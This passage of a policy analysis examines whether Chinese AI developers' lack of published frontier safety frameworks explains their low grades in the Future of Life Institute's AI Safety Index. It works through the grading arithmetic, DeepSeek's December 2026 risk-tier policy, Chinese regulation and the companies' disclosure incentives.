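# How much missing safety frameworks explain the low safety grades of Chinese AI developers

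## What is a safety framework, and what gap in grades is to be explained?

AI safety indices grade companies that build advanced AI on evidence of how they test their models, limit misuse and prepare for severe accidents. Chinese developers tend to rank in the lower half. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C) highest among nine companies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F.

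One proposed explanation for the Chinese companies' low grades is that they have not published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one, but the index lists none for the three Chinese companies. Graders who work mainly from public evidence can credit only what they can see, so a company might lose marks for not writing down what it already does. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

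### One threshold and the safeguard it triggers

A frontier safety framework ("framework" for short) is a published policy in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets the level at which each becomes unacceptable (a "capability threshold"), and specifies the safeguards or pauses that follow if a model reaches it. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then.

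OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Version 2, as excerpted by METR), for example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the same person could have managed with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, such as search engines.

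OpenAI first describes how a model could lead to severe harm, and an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves that description. Staff then test the model, trying to draw out its full ability so that they don't underestimate it. If the model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to keep suitable security controls around it during development. A model reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Reaching Critical requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

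"Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached to it, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained in 2026 that thresholds are rarely quantitative. They also complained that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks included measures against misuse of a released model, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

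A safeguard is a measure in force that limits harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, restricting access, or testing before release. A safety framework is a public promise about when such measures apply. A company could do either one well while neglecting the other.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made publishing a safety framework an expected practice. According to the UK government, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI, signed in May 2024 and promised to publish a framework before the AI summit in France in early 2025. They agreed to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the most extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now legally requires large frontier developers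 to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It has issued four editions of its index since December 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, company policies, benchmark results, news reports, and model cards, the documents developers release with a model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public evidence. Five of the nine answered, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do so.

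The staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** covers the tests a company has actually run on its flagship models, and whether outsiders checked them.
- **Current Harms** covers safety benchmarks, the robustness of safeguards, privacy, reported incidents and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** covers the published framework, judged as a piece of risk management.
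- **Existential Safety** covers strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability** covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** covers openness about models and incidents, participation in voluntary pledges, and conduct towards regulation.

Seven outside experts did the grading. Each took the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter per domain, measured against absolute standards and not against the other companies. The Future of Life Institute imposed no fixed weights on the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might care most about external testing and another about bug bounties. Individual grades stay confidential. What the public sees is the result of two rounds of averaging. Letters become grade points (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A,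 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F), the reviewers' points in a domain average out to a domain score, and the six domain scores average out, with equal weight, to the overall score:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

A company that climbs a full letter in one domain, say from D to C, therefore gains about 0.17 overall.

The overall letter grades are numerical scores rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard because a C+ starts at 2.3 (the running text of the same document gives OpenAI a C+, apparently by mistake). The domain letters seem to follow the same rule. DeepSeek's six domain letters for Summer 2026 average 0.23 if taken at face value, but its published overall score is 0.47. An F in a domain can therefore stand for any score from zero to just under 0.7, and it does not necessarily mean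 that every reviewer gave an F.

### The grades, and the size of the gap

The table compares the July 2026 grades with the December 2025 grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Each cell gives the Winter 2025 result first and the Summer 2026 result second. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still presented Summer 2026 as the current edition.

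| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Current Harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F |
| Existential Safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F | F → F |
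| Governance & Accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Information Sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- |
| Overall grade | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | C → C | D → D- | D- → D- | D → F |
| Overall score | 2.67 → 2.66 | 2.31 → 2.28 | 2.08 → 2.01 | 1.12 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 1.02 → 0.47 |

In this report, the leading three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the graded Chinese developers are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The gap is the average overall score of the leading three minus that of the graded Chinese developers. It was about 1.31 grade points in Winter 2025 (2.35 versus 1.04) and about 1.58 in Summer 2026 (2.32 versus 0.74). The Summer 2026 gap is roughly the difference between a C+ and a D-.

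The gap grew because the Chinese companies' scores fell while those of the leading three hardly changed. All three Chinese companies dropped to an F in Risk Assessment and scored lower in Governance & Accountability and in Information Sharing. Safety Frameworks does not account for the fall, since Z.ai and DeepSeek kept their letter grades there and Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D-. Some of the changes may be noise from the grading, because two of the eight Winter reviewers had left by the summer, one new reviewer had joined, and the institute had added two indicators to Current Harms. A shift of a tenth or two therefore deserves little weight. Three drops to an F in the same domain are harder to explain by a change of panel, but nobody outside can check because the reviewers' grades are confidential.

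Earlier editions covered fewer Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered only one, Zhipu AI, which scored 1.11 in December 2024. The Summer 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Zhipu AI 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. The same subtraction gives a gap of 0.56 in 2024 and 1.67 in Summer 2025. The 2024 gap was small more because the leading three scored low than because Zhipu AI scored high. The three averaged only 1.67 overall, and their frameworks earned a D+ and two D-s. Zhipu AI finished ahead of xAI and Meta despite an F for Safety Frameworks. Since the companies and indicators changed between editions, these two gaps are best read as background.

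The gap separates the three highest-scoring companies from all the others, not the West from China. The Summer 2026 edition also graded Meta (1.32), Elon Musk's xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33). Their average is 0.77, almost exactly that of the Chinese companies. Mistral, in last place, has no published framework either. Any explanation specific to China therefore has to account for Western companies that score just as low.

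### A strong and a weak form of the explanation

The claim that missing frameworks explain the low Chinese grades has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the gap would have shrunk by more than half if Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published frameworks as good as those of the leading three and changed nothing else. That is a reduction of more than 0.66 of the 1.31 points in Winter 2025, and more than 0.79 of the 1.58 points in Summer 2026. In the weak form, the missing frameworks are one of several causes, and publishing them would have narrowed the gap but left most of it.

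Lacking a safety framework can lower a developer's overall score in two ways. The direct effect is the part of the gap that arises in the Safety Frameworks domain, where graders mark the document itself. The indirect effect is any further loss in other domains that happens because the developer has no framework. Such a loss could arise because a framework commits a developer to testing for dangerous capabilities, the developer reports the results in a model card, and graders then reward the tests under Risk Assessment. The Future of Life Institute describes the testing programmes of the leading three developers as tied to their frameworks.

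Because the overall grade is an equal average of six domains, the direct effect alone cannot account for 0.79 points of the overall gap. The two groups would have to differ by more than 4.7 grade points in the Safety Frameworks domain, and the whole scale is only 4.3 points long. The Winter 2025 figures would require a difference of about 3.9 points, but none of the leading three companies got better than a C+ for its framework in that edition. The strong form therefore needs a large indirect effect. Its defenders have to show that lacking a framework also lowers grades in the other five domains, and that companies with published frameworks don't score better there just because they were already testing and disclosing more.

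The weak form is a much smaller claim, and it is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's own explanation. In the Winter 2025 results, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found the widest gaps between the top three companies and the rest in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing. It attributed these gaps to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes, and uneven use of robust evaluations. A missing framework would fall under the first two causes, but so would other shortcomings.

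## Is it true that Chinese developers have published no framework?

None of the three graded Chinese developers had published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, but this is no longer true of DeepSeek. The institute advised all three to publish one. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its models into risk tiers and sets release conditions for each tier. The policy came too late to affect any of the published grades, so a missing framework is still a possible cause of them.

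The table gives the position on 5 December 2026 for the three graded Chinese developers and four of their large competitors.

| Company | Graded in Summer 2026? | Published framework | Nearest related step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes, since 3 December 2026 | Commissioned an outside risk assessment |
| Z.ai | Yes | None known | Promised a framework at Seoul in 2024; released its GLM-5.3 model in stages |
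| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | None known | Endorsed a Chinese industry pledge |
| Moonshot AI | No | None known | Curbed help with cyberattacks in its Kimi models |
| ByteDance | No | None known | Reportedly set up an AI data and safety department |
| MiniMax | No | None known | Restricted some capabilities in the public release of its M4 model |
| Tencent | No | None known | None known |

The evidence behind "none known" is stronger for some companies than for others. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which included questions on safety practices and frameworks, so it had an obvious opportunity to share a framework if it had one. Alibaba Cloud did not answer, and the institute relied on the public record. Nobody has run a comparable check on the four ungraded companies, so for them the finding rests on the absence of any news of a framework. The finding does fit METR's 2025 comparison of twelve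 frameworks, none of which came from a Chinese company.

It also fits how little these companies publish about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including all seven in the table, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the 857 models, and only nine had one at or before launch. That count must include many minor variants that no developer would test separately, so 3.6% probably understates how much the companies disclose about their flagship models. The companies may also have tested models without publishing the results.

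Some recent steps by Chinese companies look like parts of a safety framework, but without the framework document. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit that grew out of a data team and works on data sourcing, data cleaning and quality standards, but it mentions no work on dangerous capabilities. Beijing Daily's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, though Mythos 5 stayed ahead on two tests of exploiting them. Z.ai released the model openly and offered free security audits to open-source projects. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* lists the launch as a staged release. A framework is meant to govern decisions like how to release a model with strong hacking skills, but Z.ai had no published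 rule, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have led it to hold the model back. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public release of its M4 model and would provide them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax also has no known published rule for such decisions.

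### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek releases most of its models as open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. A company that offers a model only through its own website can add filters, watch for misuse and switch the service off, but it loses those controls once the weights are public. DeepSeek's twelve-page "AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" deals mainly with this problem. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek now approves online service and open-weight release separately, so a model approved for the first is not automatically approved for the second.

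The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (roughly, "DeepSeek rewrites the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"), DeepSeek's evaluators work through three questions. They ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level. They then compare the model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models, and assign it a tier:

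- **L1:** the model is weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its "red lines", put mitigations in place, test the model without its external filters, consider a phased release, and get approval from an ethics committee.
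- **L3:** the model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis finds, and internal records document, a margin of safety below the red line.

The tiers apply area by area, so a model that trails the frontier on general benchmarks could still be rated L3 in an area such as chemistry and biology. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not release the model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the committee as newly established and says it may invite outside experts when necessary.

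This is a frontier safety framework in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek has named the dangerous capabilities, set levels, and said what follows at each level. But OpenAI measures a model's help to a would-be attacker against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, while DeepSeek's tiers shift as other developers release models. If another developer published open weights that gave real help with a biological weapon, a slightly less helpful DeepSeek model would then be L1, the least demanding tier, although the same model might have been L3 a year earlier.

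The argument for moving tiers is that a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already free to download. This is reasonable for a single release but less convincing when several developers reason the same way, since each can cite the others' models. DeepSeek seems aware of this problem, because it requires its risk estimates to record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. The red lines could also serve as a fixed limit, but the detailed analysis behind them starts only at L2.

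Outsiders must also take much of the policy on trust. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 程 also lists how to measure the safety margin as an open problem. Western frameworks also rely on judgement rather than fixed limits, as the institute's reviewers complained. DeepSeek's reported conditions apply to release, whereas eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison also had conditions for halting development.

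DeepSeek calls the document a summary, which implies a fuller internal policy. If DeepSeek wrote that policy in the autumn of 2026, graders were right that there was nothing to credit before then, but if the company had been following it for years, they marked it down for not publishing it. Two facts suggest, but don't prove, that the policy is recent: the committee is new, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned, appeared only a week before the summary.

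### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek took its red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own "Intern" models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety consultancy. They published the first version in July 2025, well before any large Chinese company had a framework, and have since released version 2.0.

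The 2025 framework sets red lines, which mark risks that the developer must not accept, and lower yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. To place a model, evaluators consider together the environment in which people will use it, the source of the threat (such as a malicious user or the model itself), and the capability that would make the harm possible. The same capability can therefore count for more in a system with access to live computer networks than in one that only answers questions. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

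The two lines divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Position | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

A developer can still release a model in the yellow zone, but only with controls, such as limiting access to vetted customers. The red-zone rule is stricter than what DeepSeek has reportedly adopted, since it can halt development as well as release.

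Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese organisation that builds AI models, had published a framework with thresholds and the safeguards they trigger a year before the Summer 2026 grades came out. This had no effect on the grades because the AI Safety Index does not cover the laboratory. The framework did not bind other developers, but Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai could have adopted it at any time, and it was available in Chinese from a respected state-backed institute. This weakens the argument that Chinese companies lacked an example to follow, or that the idea was too foreign or too politically sensitive to publish.

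### Promises made in Seoul and in Beijing

Z.ai is the only graded Chinese developer that explicitly promised a framework. It was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Its framework was about sixteen months overdue when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition. In an earlier status table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Z.ai was the only signatory without a framework. All five Western companies in the table had signed the commitments and published frameworks, though these varied in quality and implementation. Mistral, which the table does not cover, also signed at Seoul and had not published a framework by June 2026.

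In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close ties to the government. The signatories promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, test models before release (including by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker), and protect training data and infrastructure. They also promised to be more open about their models' capabilities and limitations, and to research the safety of newer systems such as AI agents.

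Much of the pledge overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but it lacks the defining features of a framework. All seventeen companies endorsed the same general text, and none had to state which capability it would treat as intolerable. No test result obliges a company to add a safeguard or stop a release. Two signatories could get the same alarming result on the same test, respond in opposite ways, and both claim to have kept their word. The pledge is still evidence of intent, but how much credit a grader should give for it is a separate question.

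### What the state requires

Chinese companies must follow a growing body of AI rules, which might reasonably be expected to contain the missing thresholds. The document with the most similar name is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260 issued version 1.0 in 2024, version 2.0 in 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026.

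Version 2.0 brought the series closer to frontier safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it covered open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than its predecessor. It also introduced principles for grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is, and how widely it has spread. TC260 goes further in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warning that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of this process might escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five governing principles includes preventing loss of control.

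But the TC260 framework is guidance for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and its stated aim is to build consensus on good practice. Its chapters classify risks, list technical and administrative countermeasures, and offer guidelines for each group of readers. Its appendices cover risk grading, the management of AI agents and the principles of trustworthy AI. No chapter or appendix is devoted to capability thresholds at which a named company must halt. The grading principles come closest, and a company could base thresholds on them, but it would have to choose and commit to those thresholds itself.

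National standards do set numerical thresholds, but mostly for content. A 2024 TC260 technical document, which later fed into a national standard for generative AI services, lists 31 risks that a provider must test for. Most concern content, such as speech that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A provider fails the assessment if fewer than 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable, or if the model refuses fewer than 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* similarly reports that a substantial part of the regulator's tests checks whether a model conforms to Party definitions of safety. A model could pass every test and still be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, if the test set did not cover that question.

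Filing makes these tests mandatory. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" have had to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch, a requirement that American companies for years did not face. By April 2025, around 2,353 firms had registered 3,739 tools, according to an analysis reposted by MEXC. The same analysis criticised the process as opaque because the authorities publish periodic lists of approvals but often give rejected applicants little explanation. Filing thus produces safety information, but the regulator does not publish most of it.

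State testers have meanwhile moved towards the dangers that frameworks address. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, issued a new version of its safety benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, it added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported another state-led benchmark in July. A benchmark gives a developer a score. Somebody still has to decide what score is too high and what happens then, and no Chinese instrument described here makes that decision for frontier capabilities. (Whether filing and state testing could fairly stand in for a framework is a question about what an index ought to reward.)

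A proposal in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) would close this gap by adding frontier safety frameworks to China's system for handling emergencies such as floods and epidemics. That system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities have been extending it to AI, and in late 2025 AI Safety in China covered a standard for emergency response to AI incidents. The paper finds that the first two phases still lack concrete mechanisms for AI, which the frameworks would supply. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities before release, and crossing a threshold would trigger measures they had planned in advance.

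The idea is attractive because officials would extend a system they already run instead of importing a Western corporate practice. The paper shows that the two are compatible in theory, but it cannot show that any ministry wants to combine them. Framework 3.0, released almost a year later, has a chapter on governance measures and an appendix on agents, but no heading in its table of contents corresponds to the proposal.

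### Why the companies stayed silent

The best-supported explanation is that Chinese companies owe their safety duties to regulators rather than the public. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules that Beijing expects AI companies to follow. The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, similarly writes that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership". State testing also fits this explanation. CAICT evaluated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI in July 2025, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. A company that has already shown its safety work to the regulator that can shut it down gains little by publishing it.

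A related explanation is that publishing can harm a company. Experts cited by Digitimes say that the authorities watch closely for AI threats and that companies keep quiet about risk to avoid damaging market confidence. The main evidence is a September 2025 South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. If the story is right, at least one company was testing for extreme dangers while its public record suggested otherwise. But the evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. The evaluation also wouldn't show that DeepSeek has an unpublished framework, because a company can run a test without having decided what it would do about a bad result.

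Weak demand at home would have a similar effect. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told Digitimes that American companies publish risk reports partly to support their fundraising. Chinese investors seem not to ask for them. Shareholders could have demanded Zhipu AI's overdue framework when the company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, but five months later the Future of Life Institute still found none. Legal demand matters too. The institute connects the latest Western frameworks with approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But the French company Mistral operates under European law and had no published framework by June either, so legal pressure does not work on every company, or had not yet worked on Mistral.

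The last explanation is that Chinese developers take extreme risks less seriously. The institute's reviewers wrote that relying on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Official priorities once reflected a similar view. In late 2025, AI Safety in China summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

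Events in 2026 weakened this explanation the most. CAICT began testing for loss of control, TC260 warned about self-improving AI, and DeepSeek made loss of control one of its four risk areas. Official bodies raised such concerns before companies included them in their documents, and by December only DeepSeek had done so.

DeepSeek's case also tests the other explanations, because the company published a framework while facing the same regulators and home market as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Chinese conditions evidently make publishing a framework less rewarding, but they do not prevent it. They are an especially weak excuse for Z.ai, which had publicly promised a framework.

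## How do the rubrics count a published framework?

The AI Safety Index grades published frameworks in one of its six domains, so a framework can directly determine at most a sixth of a company's overall score. Reviewers put companies without a framework at or near the bottom of that domain, but they don't deduct a fixed number of points. In contrast, SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scores only frameworks and leaves out companies that have none. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked what AI companies do about safety, has no category for frameworks.

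### Four indicators and one document

The Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators, which the Future of Life Institute took from SaferAI. The institute also drew on evidence that SaferAI had gathered, but left the grading to its own reviewers. On the sheet that reviewers receive, the four indicators break down into 13 rows:

- **Risk identification** (three rows) covers the known dangers a company tracks, its search for unknown ones, and its risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could cause harm.
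- **Risk analysis and evaluation** (two rows) covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that put this limit into practice.
- **Risk treatment** (two rows) covers safeguards and the checks on whether they keep working.
- **Risk governance** (six rows) covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audits, board oversight, safety culture and transparency.

For risk analysis, the ideal framework sets a measurable level of danger and the measurable strength a safeguard must reach if that level is passed. According to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 sheet, xAI's framework aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but it names no specific safeguard to apply if a model answers more.

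Nearly everything in the 13 rows comes from the frameworks. Each company's column starts with the title, version and date of its document, and most entries end with page numbers. In the audit row for Summer 2026, reviewers read that Anthropic promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and that Google DeepMind's framework describes no audit function. If Google DeepMind has auditors the framework doesn't mention, it gets no credit for them in that row. A few entries draw on other sources. The culture row uses survey answers to describe safety teams, and OpenAI's transparency entry describes how the company applied its framework to GPT-5.

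The institute's definition of risk treatment is therefore a little misleading. It refers to the mitigation strategies a company "has implemented", but most of the entries describe what companies say they will do.

The grading scale also assumes that there is a document to grade:

| Grade | What earns it in the Safety Frameworks domain |
|---|---|
| A | A comprehensive framework with clear risk identification, modelling, thresholds, mitigations and governance, and strong accountability |
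| B | A robust framework that covers the key risks, with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps |
| C | A basic framework that outlines risks and mitigations but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance |
| D | A weak framework with vague risk identification and mitigations and poorly defined governance |
| F | No credible framework |

Read literally, the scale gives an F to any company without a framework, however good its safeguards are. An F for Current Harms instead means widespread failures and minimal or ineffective safeguards, so a company can avoid one without publishing any policy.

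In Summer 2026 the five companies with frameworks got grades from B- to D. Reviewers found Anthropic's the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and a named officer responsible for carrying it out. They credited Google DeepMind for matching its thresholds to security levels from the research organisation RAND. Meta got a C- because its threat modelling was strong but its coverage of chemical and biological risks was weak. xAI got a D. Its framework had some useful thresholds but gave nobody defined authority to act on them.

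A framework's detail counts toward the grade at least as much as the firmness of its commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade still rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, though the change of panel may explain some of the increase.

### What reviewers saw for the Chinese companies

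On the Summer 2026 sheet, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share one column. Its heading lists them as having no public safety framework and names the Chinese industry pledge that all three had signed. In seven of the 13 rows, the institute's staff entered passages from that pledge in place of framework text, usually with a note that the commitments are "just for reference".

The passages give little detail compared with a real framework. For risk tolerance, reviewers could read that the pledge asks companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". In the same row, OpenAI quantifies severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

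Five rows have only "Not applicable" for the Chinese companies: the search for unknown risks, thresholds, internal advice and challenge, audits, and board oversight. The grading scale has no rule for whether reviewers should count such a row as a zero or skip it. In the culture row, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also have "Not applicable", but Z.ai has an entry about its Safety Center. More than ten full-time technical staff work there on immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

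Z.ai's entry quotes only the weaker Chinese pledge and omits the more relevant Seoul commitments, which the sheet quotes at length for Mistral. Reviewers could still find Z.ai's Seoul signature under Information Sharing, where it is a separate indicator. The omission probably had little effect on Z.ai's grade, since Mistral got an F even with the Seoul text in its column.

The institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits. The summary describes a voluntary national standard on risk management that covers many of the same topics as the four indicators, including how to identify, treat and monitor risks and assign responsibility. The state recommends the standard, but that doesn't show that Alibaba Cloud follows it. The institute let each reviewer decide how much weight to give the standard.

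### Why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- and DeepSeek an F

According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety pledges, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. The safety teams seem to have raised those two companies' grades to a D-, since DeepSeek had signed the same Chinese pledge and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, but both still got an F. One reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

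The evidence for Alibaba Cloud must have come from outside the domain's own sheet, where the company's entry on culture was blank. The institute mentions elsewhere that Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and reviewers had the sheets for all six domains.

These two grades are more generous than the scale allows. If domain letters round down like the overall grades, a D- means the reviewers averaged at least 0.7, so at least one of them gave a D- or better to a company with no framework. That reviewer was crediting a practice in a domain meant for documents. The averages behind these grades could also be only slightly above DeepSeek's, because an F covers any average below 0.7.

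The Winter 2025 grades support the same conclusion about Z.ai, which already had a D- when DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each had an F. At the time, the Future of Life Institute advised DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to "establish and publish" a basic framework, but advised Z.ai to "publicize the full safety framework". The different wording may mean the institute thought Z.ai already had an internal framework, though it didn't describe one. By Summer 2026, it gave all three companies the same advice.

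Alibaba Cloud's rise to a D- is harder to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter sheet for risk analysis and evaluation, the entries for all three companies read only "No safety framework publicly found". Six months later, the institute's staff had added a passage from the industry pledge to the row on risk tolerance. The companies had endorsed that pledge in December 2024, well before either edition. Some of the rise may therefore be due to the information reviewers were given rather than anything Alibaba Cloud did between the two editions.

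### A ceiling but no fixed weight

The six domains count equally, so a company whose framework grade rose from zero to an A+ would gain 4.3 ÷ 6, or about 0.72 points overall. No company has come close to an A+. Rising from zero to Anthropic's B- would add about 0.45 points.

A company that publishes a poor framework may also gain hardly anything over one that signs pledges and employs a safety team. xAI got a D with a published framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without one. Those grades are less than 0.6 points apart in the domain, which amounts to less than 0.1 points overall.

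Between these limits, the grade depends on how each reviewer weights the indicators. A framework with precise thresholds but no auditor might get a B from one reviewer and a lower grade from another who cares most about audits. The weights matter much less for a company with no framework, because all four indicators are nearly empty and the grade will be low however they are weighted.

A published framework also counts for more than the number of indicators suggests. The Safety Frameworks domain has four of the index's 37 indicators, or 11%, but provides 17% of the overall score. If reviewers weighed indicators equally within each domain, each framework indicator would be worth 4.2% of the total, compared with 1.7% for each of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

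### Promises, records and measurements

Frameworks are not the only promises that the index grades. Its 37 indicators fall into three groups according to the evidence reviewers mainly use:

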